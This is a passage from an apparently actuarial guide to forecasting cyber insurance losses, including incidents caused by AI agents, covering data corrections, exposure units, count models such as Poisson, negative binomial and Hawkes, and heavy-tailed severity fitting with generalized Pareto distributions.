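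Claims are often counted before their full cost is known. When Verizon did its study, 60% of the 2025 claims were still open, so the researchers left that year out of their comparisons over time. Even closed claims can reopen if someone sues. Legal and regulatory costs made up 11% of known losses in 2023 and 4% in 2024, but the researchers warn that future lawsuits may raise the 2024 figure.

Agent-caused incidents can have a further delay. A firm may discover a break-in within a day but learn only months later that an agent carried it out. If claims staff record the date they establish an agent's role, the insurer can estimate this delay the same way as the others.

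### Restoring small losses and small firms

A firm with a $25,000 deductible has little reason to report a $15,000 loss. The example's counting rule includes that loss, so paid claims alone would understate frequency and overstate average severity. The insurer can estimate the missing losses from policies with lower deductibles. If a fifth of the incidents at similar firms with a $10,000 deductible cost between $10,000 and $25,000, the insurer can add enough incidents of that size to the higher-deductible group to make them a fifth of its total.

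Without such policies, the insurer can fit a distribution that allows for the missing losses. If f(x) is the probability density of a loss of size x, and the data contain only losses above a deductible d, the density of the observed losses is

f(x) ÷ P(X > d).

Fitting this expression instead of f(x) alone avoids underestimating how common small losses are when they are missing from the data. The result is reliable only to the extent that small and large losses follow the same curve.

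The public record needs a similar correction because it overrepresents large firms and costly incidents. In the example with 10,000 incidents, the record included one in every 198 small losses and three in every five large ones. Counting each recorded small loss 198 times and each large one 1⅔ times gives the correct average of $109,400. In practice, the insurer would have to estimate these weights by comparing public records with claims from firms of the same size. Large weights also magnify data errors, since one mistyped small loss would count 198 times.

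Even after reweighting, the insurer shouldn't scale losses in proportion to revenue. Among firms with revenue below $25 million, Verizon found that the worst 2.5% of claims cost more than 7% of annual revenue. For mid-sized and large firms, the figure was below 2%. Multiplying a small firm's loss by the ratio of revenues would therefore overstate the cost of a similar incident at a large firm. It is safer to estimate losses separately for each size group and then weight each group by its share of the portfolio.

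Inflation affects both severity and frequency. The median claim in Verizon's data rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about 23%, so the real increase was about 46% (1.80 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.46). The minimum loss for counting an incident also has to be adjusted for inflation. An incident that cost $9,000 in 2019 would cost about $11,000 in 2024, so a fixed $10,000 minimum would count it only in 2024, although the harm was the same.

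### When a policy limit hides the rest of a loss

If a firm with $5 million of cover loses $20 million, the insurer pays $5 million and may never learn the full amount. Large companies often buy several policies, each of which starts to pay once the previous one reaches its limit, so one insurer's file may record only part of the loss. Many policies also cap particular costs, such as ransom payments.

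Verizon found that only about 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit and concluded that these claims had little effect on its analysis. That is reasonable for medians, but so few claims can still change an average substantially. For example, if 993 of 1,000 claims average $100,000 and the other seven are recorded at a $5 million limit, the recorded average is about $134,000. If those seven firms really lost $20 million each, the true average is about $239,000, while the median is unchanged. The problem is worst for incidents that hit many firms together. In Verizon's data on attacks and failures in widely used software, the top 2.5% of losses exceeded $100 million, and even those figures reflected coverage caps.

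A forecaster can treat a capped claim as a loss of at least the limit. When they fit a distribution, each fully known loss contributes its density f(x) to the likelihood, while a claim that reached a limit L contributes P(X > L), the probability of a larger loss. The insurer can then apply the limits again to calculate its own payouts. Without this correction, it would underestimate its clients' losses, and its payout forecast would be wrong for policies with higher limits.

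### Inferring losses from insurance prices

Insurance prices are indirect evidence of cyber losses, because a premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay. US insurers file the formulas behind many of their premiums with state regulators. Woods and colleagues collected 26 pricing schedules filed in California between 2008 and 2018 and used them to calculate 6,828 liability insurance prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue.

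A forecaster can estimate the chance of large losses from how the price changes with the amount of cover. Under one schedule, the retailer would pay $4,964 for $1 million of cover with a $25,000 deductible. A second million would multiply the price by 1.132, adding about $655. If the price equals the expected payout, the insurer expects to pay $655 a year from that second million. Dividing $655 by $1 million gives about 0.07%, which is roughly the yearly chance of a loss large enough to reach that layer of cover. Repeating the calculation for other limits and deductibles gives a loss curve.

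For each schedule, the researchers used a computer to try several types of distribution, adjusting each one until the prices it implied were as close as possible to the real ones. They then averaged the best-fitting distributions from the 26 schedules, hoping that the insurers' individual errors would partly cancel out.

Inferring losses from premiums assumes that insurers estimate losses well and charge exactly what they expect to pay. Real premiums also cover expenses and profit, which makes the inferred losses too high. If premiums are 1.5 times expected payouts, for example, the forecaster should reduce the inferred probabilities by a third. Some insurers underprice new products to win customers, which can make the inferred losses too low. The method also ignores the extra capital that insurers need when many clients might suffer losses together, which is a serious omission for cyber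 risk.

Woods and colleagues estimated that the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. That estimate is fairly useful because many insurers quoted prices in that range. Their estimate of the expected loss, $428,000 a year, is much less reliable. Base premiums for liability cover averaged about $7,200, so nearly all of the $428,000 comes from losses above the usual limits, where the curves are extrapolations. Including one unusual schedule more than doubled the estimate. Prices filed by 2018 also can't reflect today's agents, although the same method could work on newer filings if insurers set a separate price for AI cover.

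### How exclusions could remove agent losses from the data

Newer filings may instead make agent losses harder to see. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, examines insurers' filings, AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, the study found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but the largest group does neither. Romanosky and Robinson had to infer the size of that group by elimination. They also found no standalone AI policies in the filings for the regulated US market, so the prices needed for the indirect method don't yet exist there.

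If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may pay for a loss caused by an agent and record it as ordinary cyber crime, or it may dispute the claim for months. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found unstated exposure in older cyber policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in policies that don't mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The company sells AI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap.

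AI exclusions are spreading, but so far mainly outside cyber insurance. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees a growing number of insurers filing to use them. The organisation that wrote the clauses supplies standard wording for more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but Hinton notes that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these clauses. The clauses apply to commercial liability policies, so they would remove few ordinary cyber claims today. The insurer Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for some specialist policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Coalition, by contrast, expressly covers some AI-related security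 failures and fraudulent transfers.

If cyber insurers copied the broad exclusions, the incident frequency in their records could fall even though the risk had not. Suppose that 30 of the portfolio's 154 yearly incidents are agent-caused, of which 18 involve attackers' agents and 12 involve agents that the firms run themselves. A new exclusion removes the 12 from the file, because the firms' logs show what their agents did. The 18 stay, because nobody can prove what software the attackers used. Recorded frequency falls from 1.54 to 1.42 per 100 policies, although the firms suffer as many incidents as before. Anyone who used the later file would wrongly conclude that firms' own agents cause no losses.

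The insurer can reduce this bias by keeping rejected claims in its data, with an estimate of the loss, and by recording each policy's wording on AI. When it calculates the frequency of agent-caused incidents from paid claims, it should count only the firm-years in which such incidents were covered. These steps won't recover incidents that clients never report because they know the policy excludes them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents at NIST, which could capture some of these unreported incidents if firms had a reason to submit them.

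The gap may also shrink as the market develops. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that explicit AI cover will grow much as cyber insurance did. Claims under such policies would identify AI losses directly, but only for firms that bought the cover, which may well run more agents than other firms.

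## Estimating how often incidents happen

The first step in estimating a base rate is to choose the unit of exposure. This choice can change the forecast for next year, because the forecaster multiplies the rate by next year's exposure, and some measures of exposure grow much faster than others.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Suppose 1,000 firms that run their own agents had 20 agent-caused incidents last year and 40 this year. The invented figures below measure the firms' exposure in five ways. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

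| Exposure | Last year | This year | Incidents per unit | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20, then 40 per 1,000 | +100% |
| Agent deployments | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10, then 13.3 per 1,000 | +33% |
| Agent-hours | 4 million | 12 million | 5, then 3.3 per million | −33% |
| Spending on AI models | $1 million | $4 million | 20, then 10 per $1 million | −50% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 20, then 4 per trillion | −80% |

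The technology looks twice as dangerous in the top row and five times safer in the bottom row. If agent-hours triple again next year and the number of firms stays the same, a forecaster who holds the hourly rate constant will predict 120 incidents, while one who holds the rate per firm constant will predict 40.

A unit of exposure is good if doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents, other things being equal. Tokens are a poor unit by this standard. Trout and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for small gains. An agent that writes ten times as much before deleting a file probably isn't ten times as likely to delete the wrong one. Price changes distort spending as a measure, since a firm that pays half as much for the same work hasn't halved its risk. Deployments are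 easy to count, but one may handle ten tasks a day and another ten thousand.

Agent-hours are usually the best compromise for agents that firms run themselves, as long as the insurer groups the hours by what the agents can do. If clients don't record hours, the insurer can count deployments within the same groups.

Exposure should also leave out activity that couldn't have led to an incident. Anthropic's four known test accidents occurred in about 141,000 runs, a rate of about 3 per 100,000 across all runs. Only runs with internet access could have caused an accident, so the rate among those runs must have been higher, perhaps much higher.

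Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on a client's volume of AI use as well as its revenue or headcount. They report anecdotal evidence that use typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production, which can happen mid-policy. A firm that runs 10 agents for six months and 100 for the next six has 55 deployment-years of exposure, even if its application listed 10 agents.

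### Incidents against use, 2023 to 2025

In their report, Trout and colleagues compared AI incidents with AI use to try to build AI's equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No public source counts both incidents and use for the same systems, so they combined several partial measures into two indices.

The incident index averages four series:

- reports in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
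- OpenAI's figures on notices it received under EU law, its own moderation actions and its reports of child sexual abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and the same kind of abuse reports;
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which the analysts found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index averages five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across providers, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to offset the weight of consumer use in the other four.

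The analysts scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023, where they had data for that year, and then averaged them. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell each year to 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 44%, of the previous year's level. Over two years they fell to (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.20 of their 2023 level, which is the drop of about 80% mentioned earlier.

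To check whether one unusual series drove the result, the analysts removed each series in turn. The ratio still fell sharply every time, to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level by 2025. They also removed every possible pair of series. Across both tests, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

The exception, one case in 45, came when the analysts dropped both the incident database and the lawsuits. The incident index then reached 145.8 and the ratio rose steeply. The analysts attribute this partly to missing data, since the companies' own figures for 2023 are incomplete. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the finding depends on press reports and court filings. Trout and colleagues suspect that the incident database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage, which would make the fall look steeper than it was.

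Removing series one or two at a time also can't reveal a fault that they all share. For example, companies have reasons to hide AI failures, and none of the four incident series would reliably capture the hidden failures.

One comparison in the study uses OpenAI data for both incidents and usage. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%, compared with about 56% a year in the full indices. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection at OpenAI may have raised the number of violations found. The full indices may also exaggerate the improvement by comparing incidents in one part of the market with growth in another. For example, business spending on models grew 25-fold in two years, while many of the recorded incidents involve consumers.

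The index's biggest problem for a cyber forecaster is that it combines harm that happened, misuse that companies blocked and harm that plaintiffs only allege, and has no separate series for cyber incidents. Trout and colleagues argue that including blocked misuse makes their estimate of the decline conservative. That is true only if blocked misuse grew faster than actual harm, because scaling every series to 1 in 2023 cancels any exaggeration by a constant factor.

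The overall incident rate can also fall just because the mix of uses changes. Suppose 1 million risky agent tasks lead to 100 incidents, and there are also 1 million harmless chats. The overall rate is 50 incidents per million uses. If two years later there are 2 million risky tasks with 200 incidents, and 8 million harmless chats, the overall rate is 20 per million, although each risky task is as dangerous as before. Consumer chat and AI-assisted search make up much of the usage index, so this may explain some of the measured fall.

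The number of incidents can still rise even if the whole fall in the rate per use is real, because use is growing 4.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, an insurer whose clients' agents cause 10 incidents this year should expect about 20 next year (10 × 4.5 × 0.44) and about 40 the year after. The rate per use would have to fall by 78% a year, rather than 56%, to keep the number of incidents level.

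### From an average to a range of counts

The portfolio's baseline is 154 ordinary claims a year, calculated by applying Coalition's rate of 1.54 claims per 100 firm-years to 10,000 firm-years. The insurer also needs to know how far the actual number could differ from 154, which depends on how incidents arrive.

The simplest count model is the Poisson distribution, which applies when incidents are independent and their average rate is known and steady. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly n incidents is

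P(N = n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!

Because a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, the portfolio's standard deviation is √154, or about 12. In 19 years out of 20, the insurer would receive about 130 to 178 claims.

The expected number can differ between firms and change over time. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, model the logarithm of the expected count as a sum of terms for a company's characteristics plus a smooth curve for time. With exposure E added, a version for insurers is

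log λ = log E + a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + h(t).

Here the x's are characteristics such as revenue, the a and b's are numbers the forecaster estimates from the data, and h(t) is the time trend. Because of the logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the expected count. If x₁ marks large firms and b₁ is 0.69, a large firm has twice the expected incidents of a similar small one. In the public loss data that Malavasi and colleagues used, the number of events rises until 2014 and then seems to decline. Slow reporting could explain part of that decline, in which case an h(t) fitted to the raw counts would overstate the fall in incidents.

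Real counts often vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose the insurer had 120, 150, 210 and 136 claims in the last four years, with the same exposure each year. The mean is 154, but the variance is 1,544, ten times what a Poisson model would give. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which treats the rate itself as random from year to year. With mean μ and a parameter k that shrinks as the extra variation grows,

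P(N = n) = [Γ(n + k) ÷ (Γ(k) × n!)] × [k ÷ (k + μ)]^k × [μ ÷ (k + μ)]ⁿ

Var(N) = μ + μ² ÷ k.

The symbol Γ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Matching the four years' mean and variance gives k ≈ 17 and a standard deviation of 39. The range that should contain the annual number of claims in 19 years out of 20 widens to roughly 85 to 240. Four years of data give only a rough estimate of k, so the insurer should also try lower values.

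Growth can look like overdispersion. Counts of 100, 130, 170 and 216 also average 154 and have a large variance, but they rise steadily, so next year's figure will probably be well above 154. The forecaster should account for exposure and trend before estimating k.

The insurer also should not estimate k by comparing firms within one year. Some firms have far more incidents than others, so that comparison will show strong overdispersion, but differences between independent firms largely cancel out in a portfolio of 10,000. If each firm's count had a k of 0.1, which would make incidents extremely uneven across firms, the standard deviation of the portfolio's total would rise only from 12 to 13. The total varies widely when something raises or lowers the risk for every firm in the same year, such as a new method of attack.

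The negative binomial model gives a realistic spread for the yearly total but doesn't show when incidents will happen. That matters if one attack makes others more likely soon afterward, for example because criminals who succeed against one firm try the same method on its competitors. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, handles this by letting each incident raise the rate for a while:

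λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where λ₀ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident adds α to the rate, and the addition then fades at speed β. On average, an incident directly triggers α ÷ β others. If that number is below 1, the clusters die out and the long-run rate is λ₀ ÷ (1 − α ÷ β).

Suppose that α is 0.05 a day and β is 0.1 a day, so that each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more and its effect halves every week. A background of 77 incidents a year would produce the portfolio's total of 154, and the standard deviation of the yearly total would be about twice the Poisson figure. The effect is larger in the short term, when ten incidents in one day would raise the next day's rate from the average of 0.42 incidents a day to about 0.9. An insurer could use such a model to decide when to warn clients or bring in extra claims staff.

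A Hawkes model requires reliable incident dates, and it can show contagion where incidents only share a cause. If attackers learn of a software flaw on Monday and use it against 30 firms by Friday, the early incidents will seem to have triggered the later ones, though all 30 came from the same discovery. Entering claims in weekly batches also creates false clusters. A negative binomial model is usually enough to forecast the total for one year.

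### Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

For its clients' own agents, the insurer has no claims data like Coalition's. Xu and colleagues use ordinary loss records only to check the likely size of agent losses, not to estimate how often agents cause claims.

Experience without any incidents still limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose an insurer has observed 1,000 deployment-years, equivalent to 1,000 agents running for a year each, and recorded no incidents. If the true rate is r per deployment-year, the Poisson probability of seeing none is e^(−1,000r). Setting this to 5% gives

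r = −ln(0.05) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% a year.

By the rule of three, if no incidents occur in a given exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the exposure. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one incident and about 6.3 after two. If 1,000 deployments ran for a year without an incident, an insurer covering 5,000 similar deployments still could not rule out 15 incidents a year.

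The rule assumes that the insurer noticed every incident. If the insurer notices only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. The rule also assumes that the deployments are independent and that next year's will resemble them. A thousand copies of one agent running on the same model provide evidence about only that model under one year's conditions. A faulty update could affect every copy at once, and a year without incidents would not have revealed that risk.

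An upper bound isn't a best estimate, and an observed rate of zero would make a poor one. Gamma-Poisson updating combines the new data with what the forecaster already believes. The forecaster describes that belief with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The first, a, works like a number of incidents already seen, and the second, b, like the exposure that produced them. After n incidents in exposure E, the new estimate is

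(a + n) ÷ (b + E).

Suppose, using invented values, that the insurer starts with a = 2 and b = 400 deployment-years, for an expected rate of 0.5%. If it then sees no incidents in 1,000 deployment-years, the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.14%. If it sees three incidents instead, the estimate is 5 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.36%.

The starting belief matters when data are scarce. Another insurer might also start at 0.5% but with less confidence, using a = 0.5 and b = 100. The same incident-free record would cut its estimate to 0.5 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.05%, a third of the first insurer's figure. Both calculations are correct, so an insurer should publish its starting values and show how the result changes with them.

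Those values could come from tests of the agents, from failures of similar software or from experts. Malavasi and colleagues note that some researchers prefer expert scenarios to historical statistics for rare, costly events, and that the Basel II banking rules required banks to use both in their models of operational losses. Trout and colleagues suggest using agents' scores in performance tests as a partial substitute for claims data. None of these sources gives a frequency directly, because someone still has to judge how often a failure in a test would become a loss at a real firm. A forecaster who is unsure of that judgement should choose a small b, so that real experience soon outweighs the judgement.

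Uncertainty about the rate also widens the range of possible counts. With the first insurer's updated estimate, 5,000 deployments would cause about 7 incidents next year. The standard deviation of that count would be 2.7 if the rate were known exactly, but it is 5.7 because any error in the rate would apply to all 5,000 deployments. The count again follows a negative binomial distribution, this time with k = 2.

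### Projecting exposure

To predict the number of incidents from a rate per deployment or agent-hour, forecasters also need to predict next year's deployments or hours. There is no census of agents, so they look for related figures, such as growth in the capacity to run AI models. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. It estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The figures differ because running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips, which *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds to the comparison.

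Capacity is the amount of work the chips could do, while exposure depends on the work that agents actually do at insured firms. To estimate exposure from capacity, a forecaster needs to know how much of the capacity is in use, what share of that runs agents, what share of those agents work for insured firms, and how much computing each agent-hour takes. If capacity grows 4.6-fold but each agent-hour takes twice as much computing, agent-hours grow only 2.3-fold, assuming nothing else changes.

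The computing needed per task varies widely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens two recent types of Nvidia chip, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing supply, could produce if they all ran one large open model. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of some agent work. The same hardware could therefore support very different numbers of agents, depending on the tasks people give them.

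The amount of work AI agents could do also depends on which model they use. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran the most capable models nonstop, or 8 billion if they ran a cheaper model. Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use and that demand may not keep up with supply.

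Demand may also grow faster than capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, shortages would raise prices and push some users to smaller models. The number of tokens can grow faster than the number of agents, so it is no better than capacity as a measure of deployments.

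Figures from the heaviest users are even less representative. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, a pace that would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. An insurer of dental practices and haulage companies shouldn't put this growth rate into its model, though it does show that use can grow very suddenly once people find agents helpful.

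More capacity also doesn't necessarily mean more victims. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase between the polls, although Anthropic had released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June. If incidents had grown in line with a 4.6-fold yearly rise in capacity, they would have increased by nearly half in those three months. However, the polls are weak evidence about agents because they covered people rather than firms, and because agent-caused incidents could have multiplied from a low level without noticeably changing the total.

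The insurer can get better data from its own clients by asking each firm how many agents it runs, for how many hours and with what permissions, and repeating the questions during the year. Until it has two or three rounds of answers, it can run the forecast with several growth rates, such as 1.5, 2.5 and 4.6, and treat the highest as a stress test.

None of these growth rates applies to the portfolio's 154 ordinary claims, because their exposure is 10,000 firm-years, which doesn't depend on how many agents the world's chips can run. Multiplying 154 by 4.6 to get 708 claims would wrongly assume that incidents such as stolen laptops and misaddressed emails become 4.6 times as common when agents do. The baseline therefore stays at 154, and a later step adjusts the claim rate per firm for attackers' use of agents.

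## Fitting the size of losses and the heavy tail

The portfolio's baseline is 154 claims a year with an average loss of $116,000. The average doesn't show how large the worst claims could be, so the insurer also needs a severity distribution, which gives the probability of a loss of any size. Forecasters usually build one in two parts, because a curve that fits thousands of ordinary losses tends to fit the few extreme ones badly. They fit a lognormal distribution to the ordinary losses, choose a threshold u, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above it.

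### The lognormal body

A loss has a lognormal distribution if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution. The two parameters are μ, the mean of the logarithm, and σ, its standard deviation. The median loss is e^μ, and a loss whose logarithm is one standard deviation above the mean is e^σ times the median.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) fits a two-part model to 60,985 losses that people and companies reported to the Gendarmerie nationale, which polices France's rural and suburban areas. The fitted μ of 6.27 implies a median loss of about €528, close to the actual €522. The fitted σ of 1.54 means that a loss one standard deviation higher on the log scale is 4.7 times as large.

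Under the lognormal alone, only about one loss in two million would exceed €1 million. With the Pareto tail added, the model implies about seven such losses among the 60,985. The largest loss in the data was €8.07 million, so an insurer using only the lognormal would have badly underestimated the worst losses.

### The generalized Pareto tail

A theorem from the 1970s explains the choice of distribution for the tail. For a very wide range of loss distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold come closer and closer to a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. If p is the share of losses above u, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

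P(X > x) = p × [1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ β]^(−1/ξ).

The scale β, an amount of money, sets the typical size of the excess over u. The tail parameter ξ sets how slowly the probability falls for much larger losses. Far above the threshold, a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely if ξ is 0.5, 10 times if ξ is 1, and only about 8 times if ξ is 1.1. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential distribution.

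When ξ is below 1, losses above the threshold exceed it by β ÷ (1 − ξ) on average. This average grows without limit as ξ approaches 1, and is infinite from 1 upward. The variance is infinite from ξ = 0.5 upward, which makes the earlier formula for the variance of the yearly total unusable. Many papers instead report 1 ÷ ξ, called the "tail index", so a smaller number means a heavier tail. All figures below are converted to ξ.

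### The portfolio's largest claims

The insurer in the example assumes that 5% of claims exceed u = $500,000 and that β = $300,000. Both inputs are invented, as are the three values of ξ it tries. Rearranging the formula gives the loss that a claim exceeds with probability q:

x = u + (β ÷ ξ) × [(p ÷ q)^ξ − 1].

For one claim in 1,000, p ÷ q is 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50. If ξ is 0.5, 50^0.5 is about 7.07, and the loss is $500,000 + $600,000 × (7.07 − 1), or about $4.1 million.

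| ξ (assumed) | Loss exceeded by 1 claim in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 | By 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.2 million | $4.1 million | $13.3 million |
| 0.9 | $1.6 million | $11.4 million | $89.7 million |
| 1.1 | $1.8 million | $20.4 million | $254 million |

With 154 claims a year, the portfolio would have a one-in-100 claim about three times every two years, a one-in-1,000 claim about every six and a half years, and a one-in-10,000 claim about every 65 years. The insurer therefore has almost no experience of the extreme losses for which ξ matters most, although it has plenty of the smaller ones that ξ hardly affects.

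The average claim provides a rough check on ξ. At ξ = 0.5, claims above the threshold average $1.1 million and contribute $55,000 to the overall average. The other 95% of claims would have to average about $64,000 to produce the baseline of $116,000, which is plausible. At ξ = 0.9, the large claims would contribute $175,000, which is more than the baseline. This favours 0.5 but can't rule out a heavier tail, because one year of claims usually misses the rarest losses.

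### Estimating ξ from data

The most common method is the Hill estimator. The forecaster divides each loss above the threshold by the threshold, takes the logarithm of each ratio and averages the results. For k losses above u,

ξ̂ = (1 ÷ k) × Σ ln(Xᵢ ÷ u).

Suppose five claims exceed $500,000: $600,000, $700,000, $1 million, $1.5 million and $5 million. Dividing each by $500,000 and taking natural logarithms gives 0.18, 0.34, 0.69, 1.10 and 2.30. Their average, 0.92, estimates the tail's shape parameter and implies a finite mean loss. If a clerk had mistakenly typed the last claim as $50 million, the estimate would be 1.38, which implies an infinite mean.

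Even without mistakes, an estimate from few losses is imprecise, with a standard error of roughly ξ ÷ √k. The portfolio would have about 77 claims above the threshold in ten years, so if the true ξ were 0.9, the estimate would typically fall between 0.7 and 1.1. The insurer would need about 40 years of claims to distinguish 0.9 from 1, and by then the old claims would be a poor guide to current risk. Maximum likelihood, the main alternative, estimates ξ and β together and doesn't assume a pure power law from the threshold onward, but it depends just as much on having large losses.

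### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too high leaves too few losses to fit, while one that is too low lets ordinary losses bias the estimate. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) includes an extreme example, an estimate for the information sector that treats every loss as part of the tail, down to the smallest, which was $1. The resulting ξ of about 11 would put around 15% of the sector's losses above $1 billion. At most four of its 668 recorded losses could have been that large, since they totaled about $8 billion and the largest was $5 billion.

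Forecasters have several ways to avoid this:

- They can draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate of ξ for each possible number of tail losses, and look for a stretch where it stays level. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a rule of thumb of using the largest 1% to 5% of losses.
- They can plot the average excess over each possible threshold. A generalized Pareto tail produces a straight line, but only if ξ is below 1. Otherwise the true averages don't exist and the plot is meaningless.
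- They can take the lowest threshold at which a statistical test doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution, as Malavasi and colleagues did. This keeps more data, but small samples rarely give a test enough evidence to reject anything. For malicious breaches, the rule put 86% of losses in the "tail".
- They can let an algorithm fit the body and tail together and place the threshold where the whole curve fits best, which is how Dacorogna and colleagues did it.

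The algorithm set the French threshold at €9,999, above 96.6% of losses. When the researchers fitted fraud and breach of trust separately, it set thresholds of €8,999 for fraud and €14,999 for breach of trust. All three are just below round numbers, and the researchers note that victims tend to report round amounts, so rounding may have affected where the tail appears to begin. Five other threshold settings on the same data gave values of ξ between 0.62 and 0.87. An insurer should therefore calculate ξ for a range of thresholds and treat large differences as a warning.

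Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, test whether a power law that appears to fit the data well is plausible. They measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted power law, then simulate many datasets from that law, fit a new power law to each one and measure its gap. If more than 10% of the simulated datasets have a larger gap than the real one, they treat the power law as plausible. A lognormal may still fit as well or better, so they also compare the two directly.

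### Published estimates

Researchers disagree about whether the mean cyber loss is finite. Malavasi and colleagues found the heaviest tails, using 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020 in the Advisen database. Their typical Hill estimates of ξ were above 2 across business sectors and most kinds of incident, which implies that the mean loss is infinite in almost every category.

Eling and colleagues also used Advisen data, but their estimate was about 1.3. They tested 12 methods of choosing a threshold on simulated data, and the ones they selected kept only the largest 4% or 11% of losses. Malavasi and colleagues instead summarised estimates across many thresholds, which may explain part of the difference. For the SAS database, Eling and colleagues got estimates just above 0.9, with a margin of error that includes 1.

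| Source | Losses | ξ | Is the mean finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malavasi and colleagues | Advisen, 2008–2020 | mostly above 2 | No |
| Earlier studies that Chen and Wang cite | Cyber losses | 1.4 to 1.7 | No |
| Eling and colleagues | Advisen, from 2001 | about 1.3 | No |
| Eling and colleagues | SAS OpRisk, from 2001 | 0.91 to 0.94 | Uncertain |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | French complaints, 2015–2019 | 0.81 | Probably |

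Dacorogna and colleagues present their estimate of 0.81 as confirmation that the mean is finite, which they call a necessary condition for insurability. The estimate stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 when they repeatedly left out a tenth of the data, so their algorithm is stable. But other methods gave higher estimates on the same data: 0.96 with the Hill estimator and 0.98 with maximum likelihood, with a range of 0.93 to 1.04 for the latter. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own model because it fits the far end of the tail best. However, it predicts that one complaint in 200 will exceed 13 times the average loss, when the actual figure was 25 times. Most of the complaints also involve fraud against individuals and small businesses, so the result may not apply to ransomware at a large company.

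The higher estimates come from public records, which overrepresent costly incidents, and a few enormous entries strongly influence them. Neither the French complaints nor Advisen closely resembles the portfolio's claims, so it is reasonable to test values from 0.5 to 1.1, but no study shows that any one of them is correct.

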